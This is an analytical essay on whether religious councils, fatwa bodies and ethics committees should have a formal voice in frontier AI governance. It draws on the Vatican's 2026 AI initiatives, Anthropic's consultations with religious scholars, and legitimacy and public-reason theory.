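# Religious councils and other moral authorities in consultations on frontier AI governance

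## What moral authorities are and where they meet AI rule-making

On 30 October 2026 AI researchers met inside the Vatican to discuss the future of their field. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, organised the day with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Participants included the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Pope Leo XIV (2026) told the group in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* that many of the right principles are already known. He thought that institutions able to put them into practice were missing, and that these were perhaps the most urgent need.

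Companies, governments and international bodies now ask churches, councils of religious scholars and ethics committees how they should build and govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. PBS News reported in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) that executives have sought out leaders of various faiths and conceded that laboratories cannot answer the moral questions alone. People disagree about whether anyone should consult these groups and how much their answers should count.

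Sometimes the scientists advise the clergy. In *Report from the Vatican* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended the October meeting, describes a small private session just before the papal audience, at which Tegmark recommended what the Vatican's own AI commission might put forward. The scientists had come partly to recruit an ally. Tegmark acknowledged this in his public statement, saying that with strong moral leadership the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path.

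### Who counts as a moral authority

A moral authority is a person or body whose judgments of right and wrong a community accepts as guidance. It lacks the state's power to compel people and influences them only through their consciences. A Catholic who ignores the pope's teaching on contraception, for example, faces no legal penalty.

Political scientists sometimes use the term more narrowly. In *Weapons of the Meek*, Grzymala-Busse says a church has moral authority when the public sees it as representing the national interest. She looks for evidence of this in the church's historical prominence in public life, the deference politicians of all parties show it, and polls of public trust. This definition helps explain which churches governments listen to. Poland and Croatia are about equally Catholic, yet she finds that the Church has strongly shaped policy in Poland and failed to do so in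 Croatia.

The bodies that AI companies and governments consult come in four types, and they differ most in who can speak for them.

Churches with a single head are the easiest to invite because one person can speak for the whole church. The Catholic Church is the obvious example, though even its structure is complicated. When the Vatican's Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence first met, on 17 June 2026, it included representatives of four dicasteries (the Vatican's ministries) and three pontifical academies. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, describes the commission's tasks as coordinating these offices and serving as a point of reference for the Church's many AI initiatives. The possible first steps were modest: mapping what already exists, collecting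 themes, and drafting guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI.

Sunni Islam has no pope, and a Muslim with a question can ask a qualified scholar or council for a fatwa, a reasoned opinion on Islamic law that binds its audience only if they accept it or a state adopts it. Two councils can give opposite answers to the same question, so a company that consults one of them has heard one opinion among several.

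Interfaith alliances, such as Religions for Peace, gather leaders of several religions to speak together. Their joint statements represent a wide range of traditions but are less precise, since every member has to be able to sign them.

The best-developed kind of secular ethics committee is the bioethics committee, an official panel that advises on medicine and biology and usually consists of scientists, lawyers, philosophers and sometimes clergy. France set up a national one in 1983. Such a committee has no followers who obey it out of faith, so its standing depends on its members' competence and on whether the mix of people looks fair.

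These bodies are "non-state" to varying degrees. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, exchanges ambassadors with most of the world's countries. It is a permanent observer in the UN General Assembly, where it may speak but not vote, but it is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. In his October speech, Leo XIV urged the states meeting there in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a process in which his own diplomats have a seat. Vatican City State reported that his diplomats also held an event at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, where Monsignor Paul Tighe of the Vatican's AI commission explained why the Holy See takes part in the global debate. The pope's government also makes rules for its own territory, and Vatican City State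 has published its own AI guidelines.

Many fatwa councils are even closer to the state. Egypt's government founded Dar al-Ifta, the country's main fatwa office, in 1895. In Malaysia, a fatwa becomes enforceable against Muslims in a state once that state's authorities publish it in the official gazette. Such a council may give its own reading of Islamic law or present the government's view in religious terms, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whom to invite.

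### Where the rules get made

Rules for AI come from companies, national law and international negotiations. Company executives and engineers decide what to train, which values and limits to build into a model, and when to release it. Legislatures and regulators can ban uses, require tests or licences, and punish violations. Governments also negotiate international treaties, standards and declarations. These bind only the states that accept them, and declarations are usually not binding.

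Moral authorities take part in all three, mostly through consultation, in which a decision-maker asks outsiders for their views but keeps the power to decide. A formal voice goes further by guaranteeing them a place in the procedure, from a right to be heard up to a seat with a vote. The possible degrees of involvement can be set out on a scale from weakest to strongest.

1. Signing a pledge. The authority drafts principles and others put their names to them. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, according to the Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro*. This is the lowest step because each signatory then decides alone what its signature requires.
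2. Private advice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has flown in dozens of religious scholars for closed meetings and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).
3. Public testimony. Pope Francis addressed the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, in June 2024. He called AI both fascinating and terrible, and said that nobody should ever leave to a machine the choice to take a human life.
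4. A seat without a vote. The Holy See has one in the UN General Assembly.
5. A seat with a vote. Twenty-six Church of England bishops sit and vote in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament.
6. A veto. Under Iran's 1979 constitution, six Islamic jurists on the Guardian Council can block any bill they judge contrary to Islam.

The examples for the top two steps come from parliaments because AI has no clear ones. No company or regulator is publicly known to have given a religious body a vote over a frontier model. The definition of a moral authority also stops being useful in the Iranian case, because a council that can stop a law has the state's power to compel.

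A formal voice, as used here, starts around the third step. Francis spoke to the G7 because the host invited him, and the next host could choose not to invite his successor. If the G7 had a standing rule that it must hear religious leaders before adopting a statement on AI, Francis would have had a formal voice.

The scale ranks official positions, which may not match influence. Grzymala-Busse studied how churches in predominantly Christian democracies influenced policy on abortion, divorce, education, same-sex marriage and stem cell technology. She found that the most effective channels were mostly quiet ones, such as joint commissions of church and parliament, regular consultation with ministries, informal drafts of bills and the vetting of state officials. Open alliances with political parties harmed churches more and achieved less. None of her five issues is AI, and a software company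 differs from a government such as Ireland's in the 1950s. Still, her findings are a reason not to assume that a scholar at a private dinner with a company's founder has less effect than a bishop with a vote.

### Two meanings of legitimacy, and three sources of it

Arguments about whether to consult moral authorities are usually about legitimacy, a word with two meanings that Buchanan and Keohane distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has this right. Slavery was for long periods legitimate only in the sociological sense, among the people whose opinions carried weight.

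The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimate authority by people's belief in it. Philosophers have mostly wanted a moral standard, though they disagree about which. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers one that suits advisers rather well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by working things out alone. If a laboratory has to decide whether its chatbot may imitate a user's dead mother, a council of bishops or rabbis has authority on that question if following the council would help the laboratory's staff decide better on the reasons they already have. The test is demanding and applies question by question, so a council with centuries of practice in dealing with grief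 might pass it here and fail it on computer security.

The political theorist David Beetham took a position somewhere between Weber and the moralists. He held that a power relationship is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people involved, and that their thinking it legitimate is not enough. On that view, a seat for clergy in a consultation could be legitimate in a devout country and illegitimate in a secular one.

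Surveys can measure moral authority only in the sociological sense, and they show that people can respect religion without accepting a political role for it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Feel About Religion's Influence in Government and Public Life* (2026) reports that more than half of American adults say religion plays a positive part in society, and that most also want churches to stay out of day-to-day politics. Grzymala-Busse found a similar pattern in older surveys, from 1995 to 2008. In every country she compared, a majority rejected religious influence on politics or government, from 51 per cent in the United States to 89 per cent in Portugal. The figure was 72 per cent in Ireland, where the Church had been among the most influential. These questions concerned politics in general, so someone who opposes priests' involvement in elections might still accept a priest on a panel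 about chatbots and children.

Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three ways a decision can earn legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished the first two in 1999. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when the people a decision affects had a say in it. Output legitimacy comes from results, when the decision works. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from an open, fair and accountable procedure.

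A company might give a council of Muslim scholars a seat on the board that reviews its new models. The seat adds input legitimacy if the Muslims who use the model, or live with its effects, regard those scholars as speaking for them. Throughput legitimacy depends partly on whether the board publishes its reasons, whether other groups could have applied, and whether anyone can hold it to account. Output legitimacy depends only on whether the released model does less harm or more good than it would have otherwise. Scharpf's scheme does not fit this example exactly, because he had citizens and elections in mind and a company has neither. The people with a claim to a say here are users and bystanders, and no one has a list of them.

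Scholars often assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that good results excuse thin participation and popular approval excuses poor results. Schmidt and Wood explain in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) that throughput works differently. Good procedure cannot compensate for bad results or for the absence of the people affected, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both the results and the participation. However wise the scholars' advice to Anthropic in the private meetings may have been, outsiders cannot see all of what they said or what the company did with it, and this lack of transparency counts against the process. Schmidt and Wood also warn that the procedural virtues can conflict. Confidentiality may be what persuades a cautious religious leader to come at all, in which case the company gains inclusiveness by giving up transparency.

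Schmidt admits that the lines between input, throughput and output blur when organised groups take part. A group provides input when it brings its members' concerns to decision-makers, becomes part of throughput when it works inside the process, and contributes to output when its recommendation becomes policy. Religious bodies can do all three within a week, which is one reason their supporters and critics so often talk about different things.

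### Whose compliance

Compliance means that a particular party does what a rule or pledge requires. A company complies when it keeps a promise it signed or follows a rule that binds it. A government complies when it carries out a treaty or acts on a recommendation it accepted. A believer complies when they follow a fatwa or the instructions in a bishop's letter.

Religious leaders can influence their followers without influencing AI companies. A fatwa that persuades families to consent to organ donation is evidence that believers listen to scholars about their own conduct, but not that a technology company will delay a profitable release because the same scholars object. The company's engineers may not share the faith, its shareholders have other interests, and the scholars have no congregation there. A company could also keep every promise it made to a church while the church's members paid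 no attention to their leaders' views on AI.

### What the disagreement turns on

One objection to giving religious bodies a special place is based on public reason, the principle that laws should rest on reasons that citizens of any faith or none could accept. This objection does not depend on evidence, but much of the remaining disagreement depends on four questions about what happens in practice.

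- Do pledges bind? If companies that sign build their systems differently afterwards, even the lowest step on the scale is worth having. If they do not, a pledge may be ethics washing, the use of ethical promises or advisers to look responsible while avoiding binding rules.
- Do followers follow? Part of what a religious leader offers a government or a company is the trust of a community. That offer is worth little if believers make up their own minds about technology.
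- Do mixed panels settle disputes? Putting clergy and scientists on the same committee might lead the losing side to accept the result. It might also just move the old fight into a smaller room.
- Who gains from the seats? An invitation can bring in people whom AI companies would otherwise never hear. It can also cause entrenchment, a lasting gain in power or recognition for one group because it received a place that its rivals or dissenters did not.

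## The case for giving moral authorities a formal voice

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a long letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church and often a wider audience. It is dated 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the letter on labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. The speakers the Vatican invited included Christopher Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads research into what goes on inside AI models. Olah is an atheist, according to Fortune (2026).

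The encyclical and the speeches around it contain four arguments for listening to religious bodies on frontier AI: AI laboratories need critics who do not share their incentives; religious bodies reach people whom regulators and companies do not; they have long thought about how character and responsibility form; and a few people should not decide alone what AI systems treat as right. Supporters tend to treat these as one argument, but each has its own premises, and most do not justify a seat.

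### What *Magnifica humanitas* asks for

In his encyclical, Leo calls on governments to regulate AI robustly and on developers to put the common good before profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He says decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under the control of well-informed people who answer for the outcome. He also says people have a responsibility to guide AI's applications, change them and sometimes reject them, which leaves room for not building a system at all. He considers access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge, a matter of justice.

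Leo's most quoted demand is that AI be "disarmed", and he has more than weapons in mind. At the presentation he explained that he wanted AI freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", as reported in the Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). That description could cover a company that has nothing to do with weapons but uses a model to decide who gets a loan.

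The encyclical also discusses alignment, the researchers' term for making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Most alignment research concerns how to get a model to follow the intended values reliably, including in situations its makers did not foresee. Leo objects to a small group deciding the morality that goes into the systems in the first place, and better methods would not answer that objection. A perfectly aligned model would carry out its makers' moral choices more faithfully, so it would matter more who made them.

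### Critics outside the race

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) began by telling the audience that every frontier laboratory, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to stay in business and at the front of research, geopolitics, and the older pressures of pride and ambition. He believes many of his colleagues are sincere but does not think sincerity protects them, so somebody outside has to watch closely and say hard things. The pressures are large. Anthropic, for example, has raised $65 billion in a single funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

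This argument depends on Olah's unstated premise that churches and similar bodies stand outside those incentives. That seems roughly right for commercial incentives, since the Vatican does not sell AI models and is not racing anyone to build one. But religious bodies also want members, public standing and a meaningful part in a fast-moving debate, and a company can appeal to all of these interests with little more than a respectful invitation.

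Even if the premise holds, the argument shows that laboratories need outside critics but gives no special reason for those critics to be religious, since a trade union has no stake in winning the AI race either. Olah seems to accept this, because he asked for help from civil society, scholars and governments as well as religious communities.

A seat could even weaken the independence Olah is asking for. A bishop who sits on a company's review board has colleagues there, confidentiality terms to respect and a position to lose. Near the end of his speech Olah asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", and a moment later he welcomed "the start of a long collaboration". Both are reasonable things to want, but people can lose their independence through long collaboration.

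The independence argument does support giving moral authorities access to information. Olah wanted "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", and an outsider cannot tell whether a laboratory is failing without seeing how its unreleased models behave. A right to see test results and publish an opinion on them would serve his purpose better than a vote. Anthropic's confidential meetings with religious scholars offer only part of this.

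### People whom regulators do not reach

Supporters of a formal voice argue that anyone who wants the public to understand AI, or wants to know what the public fears from it, should go through institutions people already belong to. About 1.4 billion people are Catholic, and the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mostly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, represents more than half a billion Christians. No AI regulator has an audience of that size, and many of these people live in countries that have no AI regulator.

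In this argument, religious bodies carry messages in two directions. One is outward, to their followers and the wider world. Pope Leo XIV has done this often since May. In July he sent greetings to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, organises with the Swiss government as co-host. He assured participants of the Holy See's presence and openness to dialogue (Vatican, 2026). In August he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting was on human dignity and AI (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). On 2 December he urged Nobel peace laureates to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", as quoted in the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument*.

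None of this required a formal seat. A pope can speak to lawmakers from several continents in his own palace, and newspapers will report what he says. That reach is a reason to want religious leaders as allies in spreading a message, but they can already help without a formal role. Whether their followers then change their minds is a separate question, which researchers have studied in the case of *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment.

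Religious bodies can also bring the concerns of ordinary people to those who make the rules, and this is a better argument for giving them a guaranteed place. Olah pointed out that a handful of wealthy nations develop AI, that it may displace human labour on a very large scale, and that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains globally. He called this the kind of problem that the Church "has historically refused to let the world ignore". A church with parishes, schools and clinics in poor countries may well learn about lost jobs or a harmful chatbot before any ministry does. If the church's access depends on invitations, a company or government can stop inviting it when the news is bad, which a standing right to be heard would prevent.

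Giving moral authorities a vote would require more than giving them a voice, because people who vote on others' behalf normally need their authorisation. Ordinary Catholics did not elect their bishops, and they disagree with them on many subjects. A bishop can accurately report that parishioners have lost work to AI, but that does not mean they have agreed to let him decide what AI companies may release.

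### Long practice in thinking about character

Olah's second reason for coming to the Vatican was the way his company builds its models. He explained that engineers design an aeroplane part by part, whereas AI models "are grown" on an enormous inheritance of human writing. He compared the result to bringing a fictional character to life. The character runs on mathematics and software, but he considered what character to choose, and how it should treat people, to be questions for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large.

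Leo made a matching claim. "We do not possess technical answers", he told the same audience, adding that the Church did not want to displace experts but could offer "a wisdom concerning the human". In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he also accepted, in the name of the Church, Olah's invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak".

Some of this wisdom is practical. Jewish law, for instance, has long dealt with who pays when something that acts by itself does damage. Under rules that the rabbis developed from the Book of Exodus, the owner of an ox that gores another animal pays half the damage on the first three occasions. After that the owner has had fair warning and pays in full. People who write liability rules for AI agents must similarly decide how much a developer's responsibility should grow once it knows that a system misbehaves. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative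 Judaism, one of the religion's main denominations, adopted an opinion on AI and autonomous machines that covers responsibility for what such machines do.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that ideas about human character carry over to machines. Religious traditions mostly describe character as something that grows over a lifetime through family, habit, suffering, failure and forgiveness. Leo writes in the encyclical that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not mature through relationships". If he is right, much of what his Church knows about forming a good person does not apply to forming a good chatbot.

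Olah's team keeps finding things inside the models that he called mysterious and even unsettling, including internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He does not claim to know what these mean, and he asked the Church to help think about the nature of the models. In October Leo told AI researchers that machines are tools and not persons. He warned against granting them rights or legal personhood, because this could hide human responsibility and leave the people they harm facing "a faceless entity". So the two men who made the case for dialogue differ on one of the main subjects they would discuss, which Olah regards as open and Leo regards as largely settled. A company that wants a partner in inquiry might find this difference awkward, but it might also find it useful, since it would learn little from an adviser who agreed with it about everything.

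The Church may know a good deal about the people who use and build AI models, even if it has nothing to teach about the models' inner life. Olah mentioned parents worried about their children's minds. Priests, rabbis and imams have long experience with loneliness, grief and dependence, the conditions in which a companion chatbot can do harm. That experience is a reason to ask their advice on the questions it covers, but it does not by itself justify a vote, just as a hospital's most experienced chaplain doesn't get a vote on which drugs the hospital buys.

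### A check on the few

Leo's objection to a small group deciding the morality of AI is the only one of the four arguments that naturally supports giving moral authorities real power. Its premises can be stated as follows.

1. Somebody has to choose the moral outlook of an AI system, because a model that answers questions about war, abortion or raising children cannot avoid having one.
2. At present a small number of people in a few companies make that choice for a very large number of users.
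3. Nobody should have so much moral influence without answering to the people who live with the result.
4. Religious bodies can help to hold those people to account.

If the first three premises are true, they support giving moral authorities a formal role with consequences rather than a purely advisory one. A company that is free to ignore advice keeps all its power. Accountability requires that someone outside the company can demand reasons and overturn a decision, or at least get compensation for those it harms.

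The argument does not show who should fill that role, and its weakness is the fourth premise. Parliaments, courts and regulators can also hold companies to account, and voters can replace a parliament. Suppose ten engineers choose a model's values and the company adds two bishops. Twelve people then choose, and a user in Jakarta or Tel Aviv has no more say than before. If the complaint is that too few people decide, the seats would have to go to many traditions, religious and secular, and outsiders would need some way to challenge them too. Catholic teaching arguably contains the same demand. In *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, Rev's transcript of the encyclical's presentation, one speaker summarises the popes' social teaching since 1891 as holding that power must be transparent and accountable and that people should exercise it at several levels of society. The speaker adds that the encyclical applies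 these principles inside the Church as well as outside it.

Religious bodies outside the Catholic Church share much of the concern. In 2023, the World Council of Churches' central committee called on governments to regulate AI, and the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution urging Christians to help shape the technology early instead of reacting to it afterwards. Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist leaders have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. These statements show that many faiths want moral limits on AI, but that is different from claiming a seat on the body that sets them. A government could meet the World Council of Churches' request without appointing any clergy.

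The faiths also agree more easily on general principles than on specific cases. Olah reported that the leaders of many traditions who spoke with Anthropic shared one conviction, that if this technology is coming, "it must go well", which few people would dispute. They could still differ over the choices a seat would involve, such as whether a chatbot should help a user plan an assisted death or leave a religion.

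### The institutions the Vatican has and the ones it wants

Pope Leo approved the Vatican's AI commission on 3 May 2026, before the encyclical came out. *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) contains its founding rules. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, headed by Cardinal Michael Czerny, coordinates the commission for its first year. Each member body appoints one representative, and any change in membership needs the pope's approval.

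The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development reports that at the commission's first meeting, in June, members thought open dialogue with academics, scientists, business and the Catholic bishops' conferences was important. Its account does not list other religions. The commission is a sensible way to coordinate a large bureaucracy. It has no power over governments or companies, but it may help the Church speak to them more consistently.

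By the autumn Leo XIV was asking for much more. At the 30 October meeting, his commission had a chance to question AI experts, several of whom thought the industry was going in the wrong direction. According to Marcus, Stuart Russell argued that the current path is untenable, and Valérie Pisano, of the Canadian research institute Mila, argued that people mistake it for inevitable. Leo made a similar argument in his speech, telling them that AI's future depends on human choices. In a direct criticism of how frontier companies compete, he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

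In the same speech he said that the principles are known but the institutions are missing, and he meant above all international institutions. He asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy when those decisions harm them.

If the principles for governing AI are already known, laboratories have less need to consult moral authorities about them. What is lacking is enforcement, which a moral authority by definition cannot provide. A supporter can reply that knowing a principle is different from knowing how it applies. Everyone may accept that AI should respect human dignity and still not know whether a chatbot should tell a lonely teenager that it loves him. Confessors and religious judges regularly apply principles to hard cases like this. That reply seems right to a point,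 but it only supports asking them for advice and doesn't show that they should have a formal seat.

Leo did not ask for a place for the Church in the new institutions in any of the five points of his October speech. He was describing what a regulator does, and a regulator could do it with no clergy on its board. The case for including religious bodies is probably stronger at the international level than within a democracy. A working parliament can already represent a country's believers, but no parliament represents the world's AI users, and few organisations other than the large religions have members almost everywhere. The Holy See already has a place in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

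## The case against a special seat, and the proposals in between

Opponents of a special seat object to guaranteeing religious leaders a place that other citizens lack. They rarely want those leaders to keep quiet about AI. They have several separate reasons, so a reader can accept some and reject others, and a compromise that meets one objection sometimes strengthens another.

### Two voices for some citizens

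Humanists and secularists argue mainly from equality. A Catholic and an atheist each have one vote, and each can write to a member of parliament. If the government puts a bishop on its AI regulator, only the Catholic gains another route to influence.

Humanists UK, a charity that works on behalf of non-religious people, makes this complaint about British policy in general in *Government, religious groups, and civil society*. It objects to much of the Bloom Review, a 2023 report to the government that recommended a "Faith Champion" with a well-resourced office and more high-level meetings with faith leaders. Humanists UK says these plans left out the non-religious, although more than half the people in Britain identify with no faith. The National Secular Society goes further in *Rethinking religion and belief in public life*. It wants the government to emphasise individual rights and avoid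 a multi-faith approach altogether, so adding a humanist representative alongside the religious ones would not satisfy it.

Governments often give some citizens an extra voice, though. Trade unions and doctors' associations sit on advisory boards, and few people think a nurse has two votes because her union has a seat. By this argument, an extra seat is unfair only when comparable groups cannot get one. Humanists UK more or less agrees, since it accepts partnerships that offer a religious group no more than any other local group gets. The National Secular Society could answer that a union speaks for its members on pay and safety, whereas a church claims to speak on almost everything. That seems a fair point against a general seat, but a weaker one against a seat on a narrow question such as chatbots in hospices.

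Supporters also deny that leaving religion out is neutral. In a letter just before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the AI Faith and Civil Society Commission, a British group of religious, humanist and other civil society leaders, pointed out that the summit would include almost nobody from civil society apart from a few academic institutes. It warned that short-term commercial interests could outweigh long-term ethical concerns. On that view, excluding clergy leaves the discussion to companies and technical specialists.

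The models may also lean toward secular answers. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes a survey of 1,125 Americans, most of whom expected religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. The researchers tested 14 language models, and nearly all left religion out. But a company could close that gap by testing its models on the benchmark, without inviting religious leaders to a consultation. The survey also covered only Americans, who are more religious than people in most rich countries.

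### Limited attention

In the spring of 2026, religious leaders met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in New York for the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* that "at best it's a distraction" and at worst it draws attention away from things that really matter. She did not list those things there, but The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* took her to mean regulation, power and control over AI systems.

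Chowdhury thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal principles of ethics, discovered that there were none, and turned to religion for help with the grey areas. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes the more radical complaint that discussions of how to make AI good take it for granted that companies will build it. Baker wants people to ask first whether they should.

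The charge of ethics washing is a more specific version of this worry. In this account, a company under pressure for binding rules meets respected religious leaders and earns favourable coverage. Legislators and voters conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem, so the pressure falls and the company keeps its freedom to decide.

A company can benefit from the delay even if everyone in this chain is sincere, which the usual defence overlooks. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part in Anthropic's meetings, told Scientific American in *The pope is warning about AI* that the company seemed sincere and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it were not. He may well be right. In the same article Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say. She would look at what they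 do and at the incentives their business model creates.

The argument's doubtful step is that favourable coverage reduces pressure, because religious leaders often use their platform to demand regulation. Leo XIV did so in *Magnifica humanitas* and also warned about AI concentrating power, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. His view that people should sometimes reject an application of AI also answers part of Baker's complaint.

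The Archbishop of Canterbury used a seat in Britain's House of Lords to prompt a debate on AI. Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026) reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones observed in the debate that the Church of England, the Catholic Church, liberal humanists and AI experts all took a similar view, and asked why the government had not brought in a regulatory framework. The government kept to its plan, which the minister described as taking a context-based approach and strengthening regulators.

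The distraction argument is therefore much stronger against private meetings with companies than against public demands for law. It also has some force against the Faith-AI Covenant, whose partner Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive, says regulation "can't keep up". She hopes the roundtables will produce norms that companies abide by. A legislator who agreed with her might well wait for those norms instead of legislating.

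### Religion as a rule book

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks the companies misunderstand the religions they are consulting. He told the Associated Press that people conventionally think of a religion as a rule book. This fits faiths built around scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Other traditions consist much more of ritual, relationships and habits learned by living among others who have them. If a company asks every faith for its moral principles, the scriptural ones will have an answer ready, while the others must invent one or seem to have little to contribute.

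In *The Invention of World Religions*, Tomoko Masuzawa objects to the list of religions itself. She points out that people who practised what we now call Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A company that reserves one chair for each world religion is using a classification made by Western academics, which may not match how people in India or Japan understand their own practice.

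Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, worries about what AI does with religious traditions' contributions after a consultation. A living tradition can absorb ideas from others slowly and on its own terms, he says, but AI often "just throws it all together". He expects the result to drift towards the middle or towards Western religions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has more or less described the middle as a goal, saying that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views.

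Averaging people's views makes no sense for some moral questions. Suppose a user asks whether a patient is dead when the brain has permanently stopped working but a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Some Orthodox rabbis say yes and others say no, and the answer determines whether surgeons may take the heart for a transplant. Nobody believes the average of these two positions, so a chatbot that replied with a gentle remark about respecting the patient's dignity would misreport both.

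*Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the same point about alignment in general, arguing that a single moderate answer can hide clusters of judgments that rest on incompatible values. The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, adds that a model reconciles conflicting traditions before the user sees anything, so a user who receives only the blended answer cannot tell which tradition was overridden.

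Anthropic's stated aim differs from Altman's. It wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor", and does not want its models to adopt any one tradition's worldview. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended a meeting with Christians of several denominations, found the company's engagement rigorous and the discussion "pretty nerdy" in a good way. Her account is good evidence about the meeting, but it doesn't show what Claude tells users from other traditions.

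A better reply to Keane is that language models learn from an enormous body of writing, including religious texts, whether or not anyone consults a believer. That material presumably favours traditions that write a great deal down, so keeping practitioners out would leave the bias in place. A Hindu priest or a Shinto shrine-keeper who tried the model could at least say what it gets wrong. This reply supports inviting practitioners to test and correct a model over a long period, but not asking them for a page of principles. It also fits the advice in the University of Oxford's *Faith meets code* (2026), which calls the diversity of moral views "not a problem to be resolved but a reality to be surfaced". For example, a model asked about the patient on the ventilator could explain that rabbis disagree, and why.

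### Who speaks for a faith

Even a company that understood a tradition well would have to decide whom to invite. Religious leaders are the obvious choice, but they are often a poor sample of their members. The Catholic and Orthodox churches ordain only men as priests and bishops, so a panel of their bishops would contain no women. Dissenters are missing too, because institutions tend to promote people who agree with them. A priest who publicly rejects Catholic teaching on contraception is unlikely to become a bishop. If a company asks a bishop how a chatbot should answer a married woman's question about the pill, it will hear the official teaching, which many Catholic women do not follow.

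Bishops, unlike members of parliament, never face voters, which weakens the defence that every representative is imperfect. A stronger defence separates two jobs a religious leader might do. One is to explain what the tradition teaches. A bishop is an excellent witness to this because he has studied the teaching and anyone can check his account against published documents. The other is to report what believers experience and want, and a company would learn more about that from a hospital chaplain, a parish youth worker or a group of ordinary worshippers. The problem arises when a company asks one bishop to do both jobs and then says it has consulted Catholics.

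### Reasons that everyone could accept

The objections so far depend on who is invited and what happens afterwards, but the objection from public reason would hold even if the seats were fair and the advice wise. One common argument for the principle of public reason, based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, runs as follows.

1. The state forces people to obey its laws.
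2. Citizens are free and equal, so none of them has a natural right to command the others.
3. Free people who reason carefully will still disagree about God and the good life, and this will not go away.
4. A law that rests only on one side's beliefs therefore forces everybody else to obey for a reason they cannot reasonably be expected to accept.
5. So the supporters of a law owe the others reasons that they could accept as free and equal citizens.

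In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the American philosopher John Rawls applies public reason more narrowly than his critics often suppose. It binds judges, government officials and candidates for office when they deal with fundamental questions, such as basic rights. Rawls thinks ordinary citizens have a moral duty to think as if they were legislators, but he opposes making this a legal duty. Churches, universities and the media belong to what he calls the background culture, where people may argue however they like.

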